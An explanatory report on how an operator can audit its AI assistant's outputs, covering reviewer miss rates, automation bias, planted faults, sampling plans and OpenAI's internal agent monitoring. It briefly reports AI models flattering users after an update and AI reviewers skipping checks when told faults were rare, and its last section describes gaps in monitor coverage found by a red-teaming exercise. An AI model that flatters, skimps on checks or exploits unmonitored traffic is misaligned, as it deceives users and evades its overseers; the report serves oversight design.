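People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7% of targets when a target appeared 50% of the time, 16% when one appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

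Experts show the same pattern in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. About 1% of all scans in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they would have expected motivation to be higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

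People may miss the rarest targets much more often. In a game where players looked for 78 illegal items, they spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures come from *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Mitroff and Biggs's research in *The ultra-rare-item effect*.

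In a random sample of the assistant's outputs, about 99 in 100 are sound, so the company's reviewers see faulty outputs about as rarely as the radiologists saw targets when they missed 30% of them. Whether the reviewers would miss as many depends partly on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people who almost always press "absent" sometimes press it by reflex, which is unlikely to matter for someone who spends ten minutes on an output. Other explanations are that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to call a doubtful case a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame lapses of attention. The last three could all affect someone reading a long run of sound answers, but the experiments used images, so 30% is a plausible miss rate for text, not an estimate.

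If the effect carries over, it also distorts the check on the automated judge, because faults are rarest among the outputs the judge passes. If reviewers catch every fault in the flagged outputs but only half of those in the passed outputs, a judge that catches 90% of faults will appear to catch 95%.

### When reviewers see a machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They say it can result in an *omission error*, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't detect it, or a *commission error*, where a person wrongly follows the machine's advice. A reviewer who knows the judge's verdict could make either error.

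AI advice can improve people's work on average, but it makes them less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the cases audits exist to find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court filings against legal requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant and took 26% less time per requirement. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases an AI system got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw its advice.

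People don't automatically agree with AI systems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own judgment before they saw an AI system's. They switched to agree with the system in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, meaning whether they have to explain and justify a decision, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Check the box!* distinguishes accountability from responsibility, the duty to do the task, and notes that people can feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine. The company could therefore ask reviewers to give a reason for each verdict. It should require a reason for both "sound" and "faulty" verdicts, because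 people avoid the answer that makes more work.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Workers reported fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each one. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

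### How well people check AI's work

Beck and colleagues also measured the workers' overall performance, and two other studies give comparable figures. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology firm judge answers from a web-browsing AI agent while able to see its recorded steps. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists looked for errors that researchers had planted in 200 written reports.

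| Material | Errors caught | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from company reports | 31% to 82%, depending on the kind of error | 48 seconds |
| Answers from a web agent | 54% | Just under 4 minutes |
| Radiology reports | 80% to 89%, depending on seniority | 25 seconds for the fastest reader |

The online workers corrected 82% of misspelled figures, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures count, although the rules were on every screen. In the agent study, half the answers were wrong. The published results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each of two displays, the standard one and a new one designed to help them. The new display raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

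*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the share of notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

Most of these people were not trained auditors, so the company's reviewers might make fewer errors. But errors were common in the first two studies, and reviewers who see one fault in 100 outputs might make more.

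### A written standard and a second reviewer

Telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to be enough, because people have little voluntary control over the low-prevalence effect, as Wolfe explains in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Describing more precisely what to look for may help. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for both specific objects and anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. A standard such as "the refund must not exceed the amount paid" should therefore work better than "the answer must be appropriate".

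The company can test whether the standard is clear by having two people independently review the same random sample of outputs, say 1,000, and comparing their verdicts.

| | B: faulty | B: sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: sound | 4 | 986 | 990 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 992 outputs, or 99.2%, but two people who passed everything unread would agree on 100%. *Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance:

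κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each mark 1% of outputs as faulty and agree on 99.2% of all outputs. By chance, they would both say "faulty" in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases and "sound" in 0.99 × 0.99, which adds up to 98.02%. Kappa is therefore (0.992 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Hippo* (2026), two people agreed on 97.5% of 200 agent runs but had a higher kappa, 0.95, because their verdicts were split more evenly between the two labels.

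Kappa also depends on the question reviewers are asked. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people agreed perfectly on whether an agent's final answer was correct, but they agreed in only 24 of 42 cases, a kappa of 0.17, on whether the agent had replaced a wrong value from one of its tools without saying so. A kappa this low suggests that the standard needs rewriting before anyone uses it to calculate a fault rate. Kappa is uninformative when nearly all labels are the same, so the company should include plenty of flagged outputs in its double reviews.

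A second reviewer can check just a sample of the outputs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students marked agents' runs against a written list of requirements. A second person independently marked 30% of the runs from three agents, and a third settled any disagreements. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.88.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high if both reviewers start from the same AI draft, as Beck and colleagues warn. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 between two people who each finalised labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted. These figures may overstate how far the two would have agreed without the drafts.

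Agreement also does not show how many faults both reviewers missed. B found six of the ten faults that A found, so B's sensitivity would be about 60% if all ten were real and the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. But some faults are harder to see than others. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who searched the same displays twice missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. If A and B tend to miss the same faults, B's true sensitivity is below 60%.

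### Planting known faults

A direct way to measure reviewers' sensitivity is to plant outputs with known faults in the review queue. Many countries require a similar check in airport baggage screening, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

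If the company plants 100 known faults a month among its 4,000 random audits, the extra reading costs $400. If reviewers catch 70 of them, their sensitivity is about 70%, plus or minus 9 percentage points. The company can then divide the measured fault rate of 0.65% by 0.70 to get the true rate of 0.93%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for reviewers who raise no false alarms. To remove false alarms, a second reviewer can recheck the 26 or so real outputs that the first reviewers marked as faulty, for about $100. The company must exclude the planted faults when it calculates the fault rate. It should also repeat the test every month so that it can recognize a fall in sensitivity, such as from 90% to 70%, as a change in the reviewers rather than in the system.

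Planted faults may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students found 68% of rare targets without planted ones and 76% with them. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and it didn't extend to a kind of target the researchers never planted. Planting faulty refunds in the queue might therefore not help a reviewer notice a privacy breach. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what two screeners achieve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which used bursts of frequent targets, increased false alarms as well as detection.

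*Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that invented faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so planting them can overstate reviewers' sensitivity. The company can reduce this risk by reusing real faults from past audits and complaints, with the customers' details changed. Faults from complaints are especially useful because past audits contain only the faults that some reviewer caught.

### Hiding why an output was chosen

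Reviewers may look for faults in an output if they know the judge flagged it, and may skim an output if they know it was drawn at random from a reliable request type. The company can prevent both by shuffling random and targeted audits into one unlabeled queue. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* used this design to check an automated detector. The study shuffled 30 events the detector had flagged with 30 it hadn't, hid the flags from two reviewers, and weighted the results by the real size of each group. One reviewer's verdicts implied that the detector caught 50% of the events it was meant to catch, and the other's implied 71%.

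Shuffling also makes faults more common in the reviewer's queue. If the company mixes 1,000 flagged outputs with 3,000 passed ones, 3.7% of the queue is faulty, compared with 0.1% in a queue of passed outputs alone.

Reviewers' beliefs about the fault rate may matter too. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which the reviewers appear to have been AI models. Of the 40 reviews in which the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts were faulty, 29 included no checks. Every reviewer who knew the true figure, 30%, made at least one check. People may react differently, but the company loses nothing by withholding a request type's fault record from the people who audit it.

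To test whether seeing the flags affects reviewers' verdicts, the company can show the flags for a random half of the flagged outputs and compare how often reviewers mark each half as faulty. For urgent corrections, the judge's reasons can save time, so reviewers can record their own verdict first and then see the judge's verdict and reasons. The company should use the reviewers' first verdict to measure the fault rate.

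### Reading more outputs or reading them better

The same reviewers could read twice as many outputs by spending half as long on each. The table assumes that they catch 60% of faults when they spend five minutes on an output and 90% when they spend ten, with no false alarms. The corrected rate uses reviewers' sensitivity, the share of faults they catch, as measured with 100 planted faults.

| | 8,000 quick audits | 4,000 careful audits |
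|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 45 | 33 |
| Measured fault rate | 0.56% ± 0.16 points | 0.84% ± 0.28 points |
| Corrected fault rate | 0.93% ± 0.31 points | 0.93% ± 0.32 points |

Quick reading finds more faults here than slow reading because halving the time per output doubles the number of outputs read but cuts sensitivity by only a third. Without a correction for reviewer errors, though, quick reading gives a narrow interval that excludes the true fault rate. With the correction, quick and slow reading give about equally good estimates of the rate.

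Whether quick or careful review is better depends on how many more faults reviewers catch when given extra time, and the evidence on that is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, but slower workers were more accurate once the analysis allowed for other differences between them. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 65% of wrong answers with the display that took longest to use and 39% with a faster one, but the tasks differed between displays. Forcing people to wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, according to Becker and colleagues. The company can measure the effect of extra time on its own reviewers by planting the same kinds of fault in a quick queue and a careful one.

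When audits correct faults, how thoroughly to review each output depends on how much the faults would cost. For account actions, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% saves 0.2 × 10% × $1,600, or $32 per audit, which would pay for 80 more minutes of a reviewer's time. For refund disputes, the same improvement saves $1.28, enough to pay for about three minutes. When reviewers are scarce, reading every account action a second time can be more useful than reading refund disputes once. If the first reviewer misses 30% of faults and the second catches only a tenth of those, the second reading still avoids $4.80 in losses on average, compared with $4.48 for the first reading of a refund dispute.

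In *TRAIL* (2025), annotating one agent run took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of verification brought the total to nearly two hours. Reviewers changed only about 5% of the labelled steps they rechecked, so an operator might reserve this much checking for runs where an error would do the most harm.

A manager who sees only the number of completed audits won't notice if they become shallower. Bodkin and colleagues found this pattern in software projects at 224 organisations. For code changes made without AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to June 2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level. For changes made with AI, comments fell to 36% of that level. Cleaner code could explain some of the decline. Planting known faults in the code would test whether reviewers had also become less likely to notice mistakes.

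## Raising and lowering audit rates as results come in

An audit rate that was right in January may be too low by March if the assistant or its customers' requests have changed. Factories have long had rules for when to inspect more or less. The company can borrow from these rules, though they were designed for steadier production than an AI system offers.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In *acceptance sampling*, a customer receives goods in batches called *lots* and inspects a random sample of n items from each. If at most c of the sampled items are defective, the customer accepts the lot. Otherwise the customer sends it back or has every item checked.

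The *operating characteristic curve* shows how likely a sampling plan is to accept a lot at each possible defect rate. Suppose the company treats each day's 1,500 refund disputes as a lot and tolerates a fault rate of 1.5%. The standard US tables, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, call for auditing 125 disputes a day and accepting the day's work if at most five are faulty. A stricter plan, called *tightened inspection*, allows at most three.

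| True fault rate | Chance of acceptance, normal plan | Chance of acceptance, tightened plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 2% | 96% | 76% |
| 4% | 62% | 26% |
| 8% | 6% | 0.8% |

At the true rate of 4%, the company would accept about six days in ten under the normal plan. A plan that separates good lots from bad ones more sharply needs a larger sample. In one of the chapter's examples, an inspector who checks 51 items from a lot of 500 can accept most lots with 5% defective items and reject about 80% of lots with 15%. To reject 80% of lots with 8% defective items instead of 15%, the inspector has to check 226.

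Sampling in two stages saves some of this work. For a lot of 1,000 items, the chapter compares a single sample of 134 with a two-stage plan that starts with a sample of 88. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample includes at most one defective item, rejects it if there are four or more, and draws another 88 if there are two or three. The two-stage plan protects the customer about as well as the single sample and requires fewer inspections on average at every defect rate.

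### Switching between levels of inspection

A customer who receives lot after lot can also use the supplier's record to decide how much to inspect. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) gives rules for this. The military dropped the standard in 1995, but civilian standards still use versions of it.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row |
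| Tightened to normal | Five accepted lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted lots in a row with few defects in total, and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected lot, a borderline sample, or irregular production |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five rejected lots in total, until the supplier corrects the cause |

Inspection becomes stricter after a few bad results but eases only after a long run of good ones. If the assistant's fault rate on refund disputes were 4%, normal inspection would last 5.6 days on average, and five rejections under tightened inspection would take about another week. The company would then stop accepting the assistant's work on these disputes, within about two weeks of the start. But 125 audits a day is 3,750 a month, so this one request type would use nearly the whole budget.

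A later US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, adds that inspectors may return from tightened to normal inspection only after someone has corrected the cause of the defects, so five lots that pass by chance are not enough.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Some products come off a line one at a time, with no lots to accept or reject. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of acceptance sampling, published a plan for them in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

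1. Check every item until i sound items in a row have passed.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. At the first defective one, go back to step 1.

If each item has the same probability p of being defective, the share of items inspected in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ).

Suppose the company uses i = 50 and f = 1/10 for refund disputes. At a fault rate of 4%, (1 − p)ⁱ is 0.96⁵⁰, or 0.13, so F is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13), or 46%. That means about 20,700 audits a month, which cost $83,000. The table compares the plan with auditing every dispute. The net gain is the loss avoided minus the cost of the audits, assuming the company again fixes 80% of the faults it finds in time.

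| Fault rate | Share audited under the plan | Net gain a month, Dodge's plan | Net gain a month, auditing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | −$17,000 | −$108,000 |
| 2% | 23% | −$8,000 | −$36,000 |
| 4% | 46% | $50,000 | $108,000 |
| 8% | 88% | $348,000 | $396,000 |

If the company knew the fault rate, it would do better to audit every dispute when the rate was above the break-even point of 2.5% and none when it was below. Dodge's plan is useful when the company doesn't know the rate, because it loses little when faults are rare and moves close to full checking when they are common.

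The plan is hard to staff. At a fault rate of 4%, full checking lasts an average of 167 disputes and sampling 250, so the company would go through the full cycle three or four times a day. Keeping up with incoming disputes takes about 56 reviewers during full checking and six during sampling. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an industrial standard since replaced or withdrawn, allows such plans only where inspection is quick and enough staff are available for a sudden return to full checking.

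Hryniewicz considers this abrupt return the plan's weakest point and reviews several fixes. In one, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second defective item soon after the first, usually within the next i items they inspect. This helps when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the chance of a second fault within 50 audits is only 22%. At 4%, it is 87%, so the company would still switch often. In another fix, inspectors move through several sampling fractions, checking a smaller share of items as the good record grows.

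Dodge's plan also guarantees a limit on the share of items that leave the line defective. If inspectors correct every defective item they find, that share is p × (1 − F). With i = 50 and f = 1/10, it never exceeds about 2.2%, whatever the value of p. But the company can't fix every fault in time, so a high enough fault rate would push the share above that limit even if the company checked every output.

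The guarantee also depends on the fault rate, p, staying constant. If p could change at the worst possible moments, the limit would be 15% instead of 2.2%. Hryniewicz notes that critics find this worst case unrealistic and prefer to study a process that runs well and then suddenly gets worse. When one output in ten is audited, an average of nine faults go unchecked before a reviewer catches one, and in refund disputes those nine cost $1,800.

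### Why a good record should lapse

The military standard requires each lot to consist of items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. An AI system's outputs don't come in such lots, so the operator has to define them. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that proposes using these methods for AI agents, suggests treating one workflow's output over a day or a week as a lot. If the sample is bad, people review the whole lot. The operator should also start a new lot at every change to the system, since output from before and after a release comes from two different systems.

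When customers already have the outputs, the company can respond to a rejected batch only by rechecking the day's remaining 1,375 refund disputes and correcting any errors it still can. At a fault rate of 4%, this costs $5,500 and avoids about $8,800 in losses if reviewers find the errors in time.

A more serious difference is that all four request types use the same model. Factories can judge each kind of defect separately because a worn tool on one line needn't affect another. But a new model can suddenly change responses to every request type, as happened across ChatGPT when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users.

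Suppose refund disputes had a fault rate of 2% over 3,600 audits last year, and a new model then doubles it to 4%. If the company adds the first 300 audits of the new model to the old ones, it gets 84 faults in 3,900 audits, or 2.2%, which is barely above the old rate.

Industrial rules allow reduced inspection only while production is consistent. Under the military standard, reduced inspection ends when production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed. US agricultural rules let inspectors skip half or three quarters of a producer's lots, but only if all lots can be expected to be of essentially the same quality, according to *Description and qualification*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. An operator that has just replaced its AI model can't expect the new outputs to match the old ones in quality, so it no longer has that reason to check fewer of them.

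### Exploring and exploiting

Switching rules treat each request type separately, but the company has to share limited reviewer time among all of them. It must divide audits between *exploiting* what it knows, by auditing types where it has found serious faults, and *exploring* types it knows less about. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while spending money on each play.

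A simple rule, called *ε-greedy*, works like this for the company:

1. Audit a few outputs of each type.
2. Estimate the value of an audit for each type: measured fault rate × loss per fault × chance of fixing the fault in time.
3. For each new audit, choose a type at random with probability ε, say 10%. Otherwise choose the type with the highest estimated value.
4. Add the result to that type's record and repeat from step 2.

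Without the random choices, the company could abandon its most valuable audits because of bad luck. If it starts by auditing 20 account actions, there is a 12% chance that none is faulty. It would then estimate the value of auditing account actions at zero, switch to refund disputes, where an audit avoids $6.40 instead of $160, and never switch back. With ε at 10%, about 100 of the 4,000 monthly audits still go to account actions. Those audits would reveal about ten faults, and the company, following the rule, would return to favoring account actions.

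Another family of rules uses the highest plausible value instead of the best estimate. After 20 clean audits, the fault rate for account actions could still be nearly 14%, which would make an audit worth more than $220. The company would therefore keep checking these actions until it had a more precise estimate of the rate.

Exploration is expensive if it displaces useful audits. Moving 300 audits a month from account actions to general questions gives up about $48,000 in avoided losses, while paying reviewers for 300 more audits costs $1,200. The company should therefore add audits for exploration rather than move existing ones, if it can find the reviewers.

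Henderson and colleagues tested such rules on tax audits, a problem with thousands of choices instead of four. Their risk-weighted draw found almost as much unreported tax as auditing only the returns with the highest predictions, and it estimated the average far more accurately.

One setting controls how strongly the method favours returns with high predictions. At low values, every return has a similar chance of an audit, which makes the estimate steadier but finds less money. Setting a minimum chance for each group of returns also makes the estimate steadier. The risk-weighted draw also audited fewer honest taxpayers than random selection did. About 38% of its audits changed the tax bill by less than $200, compared with about 53% of random audits.

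Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found at least as much money as any other method, which is surprising because it involves no deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns varied its choices enough for it to keep learning. They warn that this might not hold with more taxpayers and a larger budget. The company shouldn't rely on it either, because a rule that picks among four request types has far fewer chances to explore by accident.

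Auditing uncertain cases more often didn't help in the study. The predictions were least certain for people with high incomes, so this method audited them more often, but it found no more money. Some outputs are hard to predict no matter how many of them reviewers check.

In the study, results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could use only the results from 2006. An operator whose reviewers are a month behind has a similar problem, because it may be choosing what to audit based on the faults of a model it has already replaced.

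### When scrutiny confirms itself

Reviewers can find faults only in the outputs they audit. Suppose the company handles refund disputes about goods and about subscriptions, both with a fault rate of 4%, and audits 900 of the first and 100 of the second. It will find about 36 faults in the goods disputes and four in the subscription disputes. If it then divides next month's audits in proportion to the faults found, nine tenths will go to goods again, and the results will seem to justify that.

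*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in software that sends police patrols where past records show the most crime. The model is an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

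If crime is equally common in both areas, the urn method can't show it. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, and which one occurs depends on chance in the early results. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second.

The researchers also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California. They took the starting number of balls from police records, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second, and the crime rates from estimates of drug use. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but in the simulation that share rose to 100%.

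Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the patrol goes. When reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the model's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the right share but still too high. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. Customer complaints would weaken the loop in the same way for the company, but some customers complain much less than others.

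Sending every patrol to the area with more crime is sometimes right. Ensign and colleagues judge the result by whether patrols are proportional to crime, whereas an operator that wants to correct as many costly faults as possible should concentrate its audits, as the break-even rule implies. But if the operator stops auditing a request type, its records will show no new faults there even if the fault rate rises tenfold. And if two types are equally faulty, which customers have faults corrected shouldn't depend on luck.

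### The choice of what to look for

Audits can also fall unevenly across groups because of what the selection rule is meant to find. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, because the tax agency doesn't record it, and calculated a range for the true difference in audit rates. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%.

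Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and the gap persisted among people who had under-reported similar amounts of tax.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other selection rules. Targeting overclaimed credits, as the agency's main programme for these claimants did, selected Black claimants more often than others, while targeting the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often. The biggest under-reporters in the group were disproportionately not Black and tended to hide business income, and only part of what they owed showed up as an overclaimed credit.

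This is evidence of a poorly chosen target more than of a feedback loop like the one in the urn. Changing the target would mean more audits of business income, which cost more but would also find more unpaid tax. The company could make a similar mistake if it looked only for refunds that were too high, because it would miss customers whose valid claims the assistant had refused.

Uneven checking of the assistant's work hurts the customers whose requests nobody checks, because an audit can help the customer who received the work. With tax audits, the burden falls instead on the honest taxpayers who are audited.

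### What the corrections leave unsolved

The simplest correction is to compare faults per audit instead of the number of faults. In the refund example, 36 faults in 900 audits and four in 100 both give 4%, so the apparent difference disappears. But four faults in 100 audits are consistent with a true rate from about 1.6% to 9.8%, and a type with no audits has no measured rate. The comparison is fair only if reviewers choose outputs the same way in both groups. If they pick suspicious disputes about goods and random ones about subscriptions, goods will look worse even if they aren't.

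Sampling weights correct for uneven selection. In the version Ensign and colleagues use, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered in an area that gets 90% of patrols, and 10% of those discovered in the area that gets 10%. The remaining records reflect the true proportions, and in the simulations the patrols settled near the right shares. A weighted estimate makes the same correction without discarding data. Both methods assume that people are equally likely to notice a given problem in either place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track true crime rates. Reviewers may likewise find more faults in a request type where they expect them, which is another reason to hide why an output was chosen.

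A random floor provides some evidence about every type of request, but it can be too low to protect small groups within a type. If 1% of customers write in Portuguese, 300 audits of general questions will include about three of their requests. To notice that the assistant serves these customers badly, the company would need a separate floor for them.

None of these corrections helps if the written standard leaves out a kind of fault. Even a perfectly random sample would then give a precise estimate of a fault rate that excludes those faults.

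### An update rule for the assistant

The company can combine these ideas in one rule. It starts with 300 audits a month for each of general questions, billing changes and refund disputes, and assigns the other 3,100, or 775 a week, to account actions. Reviewers draw outputs at random within each type. The company uses past audits to set a usual fault rate for each type, then sets a trigger that a single sample has less than a 2% chance of reaching if the type's fault rate hasn't changed.

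| Request type | Sample | Faults expected | Trigger | Chance that one sample reveals a doubled fault rate | Extra loss a month if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 300 a month | 1.5 | 5 | 18% | $20,000 |
| Billing changes | 300 a month | 6 | 12 | 54% | $150,000 |
| Refund disputes | 300 a month | 12 | 20 | 83% | $360,000 |
| Account actions | 775 a week | 78 | 96 | Over 99% | $1,000,000 |

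The test can easily miss a rise in faults among general questions, where a missed rise does the least harm. Complaints and the automated judge's flags can prompt targeted audits, but the results of those audits don't count towards the triggers. If they did, the company could set off a trigger just by looking harder for faults.

When a type reaches its trigger, the company raises its audits to 300 a week, or to all 1,250 for account actions. It can do this before the month ends without causing extra false alarms, because the count of faults in a sample can only rise. For one of the first three types, the 900 extra audits cost $3,600 a month in overtime. If the company took them from account actions instead, it would give up $144,000 in avoided losses.

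If two of the next four weekly samples also reach the trigger, the company requires a person to approve requests of that type until it has corrected the cause. For account actions, the trigger rises to 148 because the sample is larger. A type whose fault rate hasn't changed has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the trigger in two of four samples, while refund disputes with a doubled fault rate have a 98% chance.

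The company lowers a type's audit rate to its starting level after four weekly samples in a row stay below the trigger, provided it has corrected any cause it found and hasn't changed the assistant in the meantime. If the fault rate were still double, refund disputes would pass this test less than 0.1% of the time and billing changes about 4%. General questions would pass 44% of the time, which the company can accept because the extra loss is small.

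Every type gets at least 300 random audits a month. Account actions stay at 775 audits a week until the company has strong evidence that their fault rate is below the break-even rate of 0.25%. By the rule of three, that takes 1,200 audits in a row without a fault.

**Resetting after a change.** When the company adopts a new model, every type goes to the higher audit rate for at least four weeks, and earlier results no longer count towards lowering it. The old usual error rates remain the standard, so that a worse model doesn't lower it. A change to the instructions or tools for one type resets only that type, but a change to anything the types share resets them all. The supplier's contract should require notice of model changes so that the company knows when to reset its rates.

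A full reset takes about 4,600 extra audits and costs $18,400. If a new model doubled every fault rate, losses would rise by $1.53 million a month. A company that replaces its model every month would always audit at the higher rate, and its audit bill would rise from $16,000 to $34,400 a month.

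## Audit rates in practice, in standards and in law

The update rule above specifies how many outputs of each type reviewers read and how those outputs are sampled, but operators seldom publish either. OpenAI has released several figures on how its own AI agents are checked, but most cover review by automated judges rather than by people.

### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI said that one of its most capable models reviewed 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The reviewing model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything an agent saw and did, including its recorded reasoning. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations went to human reviewers.

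If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people received one run in 20,000, or about seven a day. That figure shows how often the monitor found something that looked serious. Estimating how often it missed something also requires the number of unflagged runs that people read at random, which these figures don't include. Suppose OpenAI's staff had read 3,000 random unflagged runs and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged runs could still be faulty, which is about 20,000 runs, or twenty times as many as people received. Lowering that limit to 1,000 runs would take 60,000 clean audits, or $240,000 at the invented company's $4 each. The actual cost would probably be higher, because an agent's run usually takes longer than ten minutes to read.

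OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with its employees' own reports and found that the monitor had flagged everything the employees reported, plus further cases. This is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because employees, like customers, report only what they notice.

The coverage figure also depends on which traffic is included. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI that was partly meant to estimate how much of the agents' work the company monitors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they estimated that 75% to 94% of one broad category of agent traffic was meant to reach a monitor. They put the figure at 99.2% for the coding agents' part of that traffic, but estimated that about 10% of the eligible coding traffic probably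 went unmonitored between May and July. The last estimate is very uncertain because nobody had logged the necessary data. OpenAI's staff had already identified the cause and fixed it during the exercise, and the company was expanding the whole system at the time.

OpenAI described the expanded system in October 2026. Its automated layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews runs, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond after these. OpenAI says its evaluations of the system include simulated attacks, tests on recorded incidents, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could supply what the March figures lack if people read a known number of randomly chosen runs that the monitors had passed.

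OpenAI also sets deadlines for people to respond. In March, the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a stricter rule, under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is workable at seven alerts a day. The invented company's judge flags about 1,900 outputs a day, and reading them all would take about 72 reviewers instead of five, even without a deadline. An operator that wants to halt flagged processes by default therefore needs a judge that raises very few false alarms, or must limit the rule to a small class of dangerous actions.

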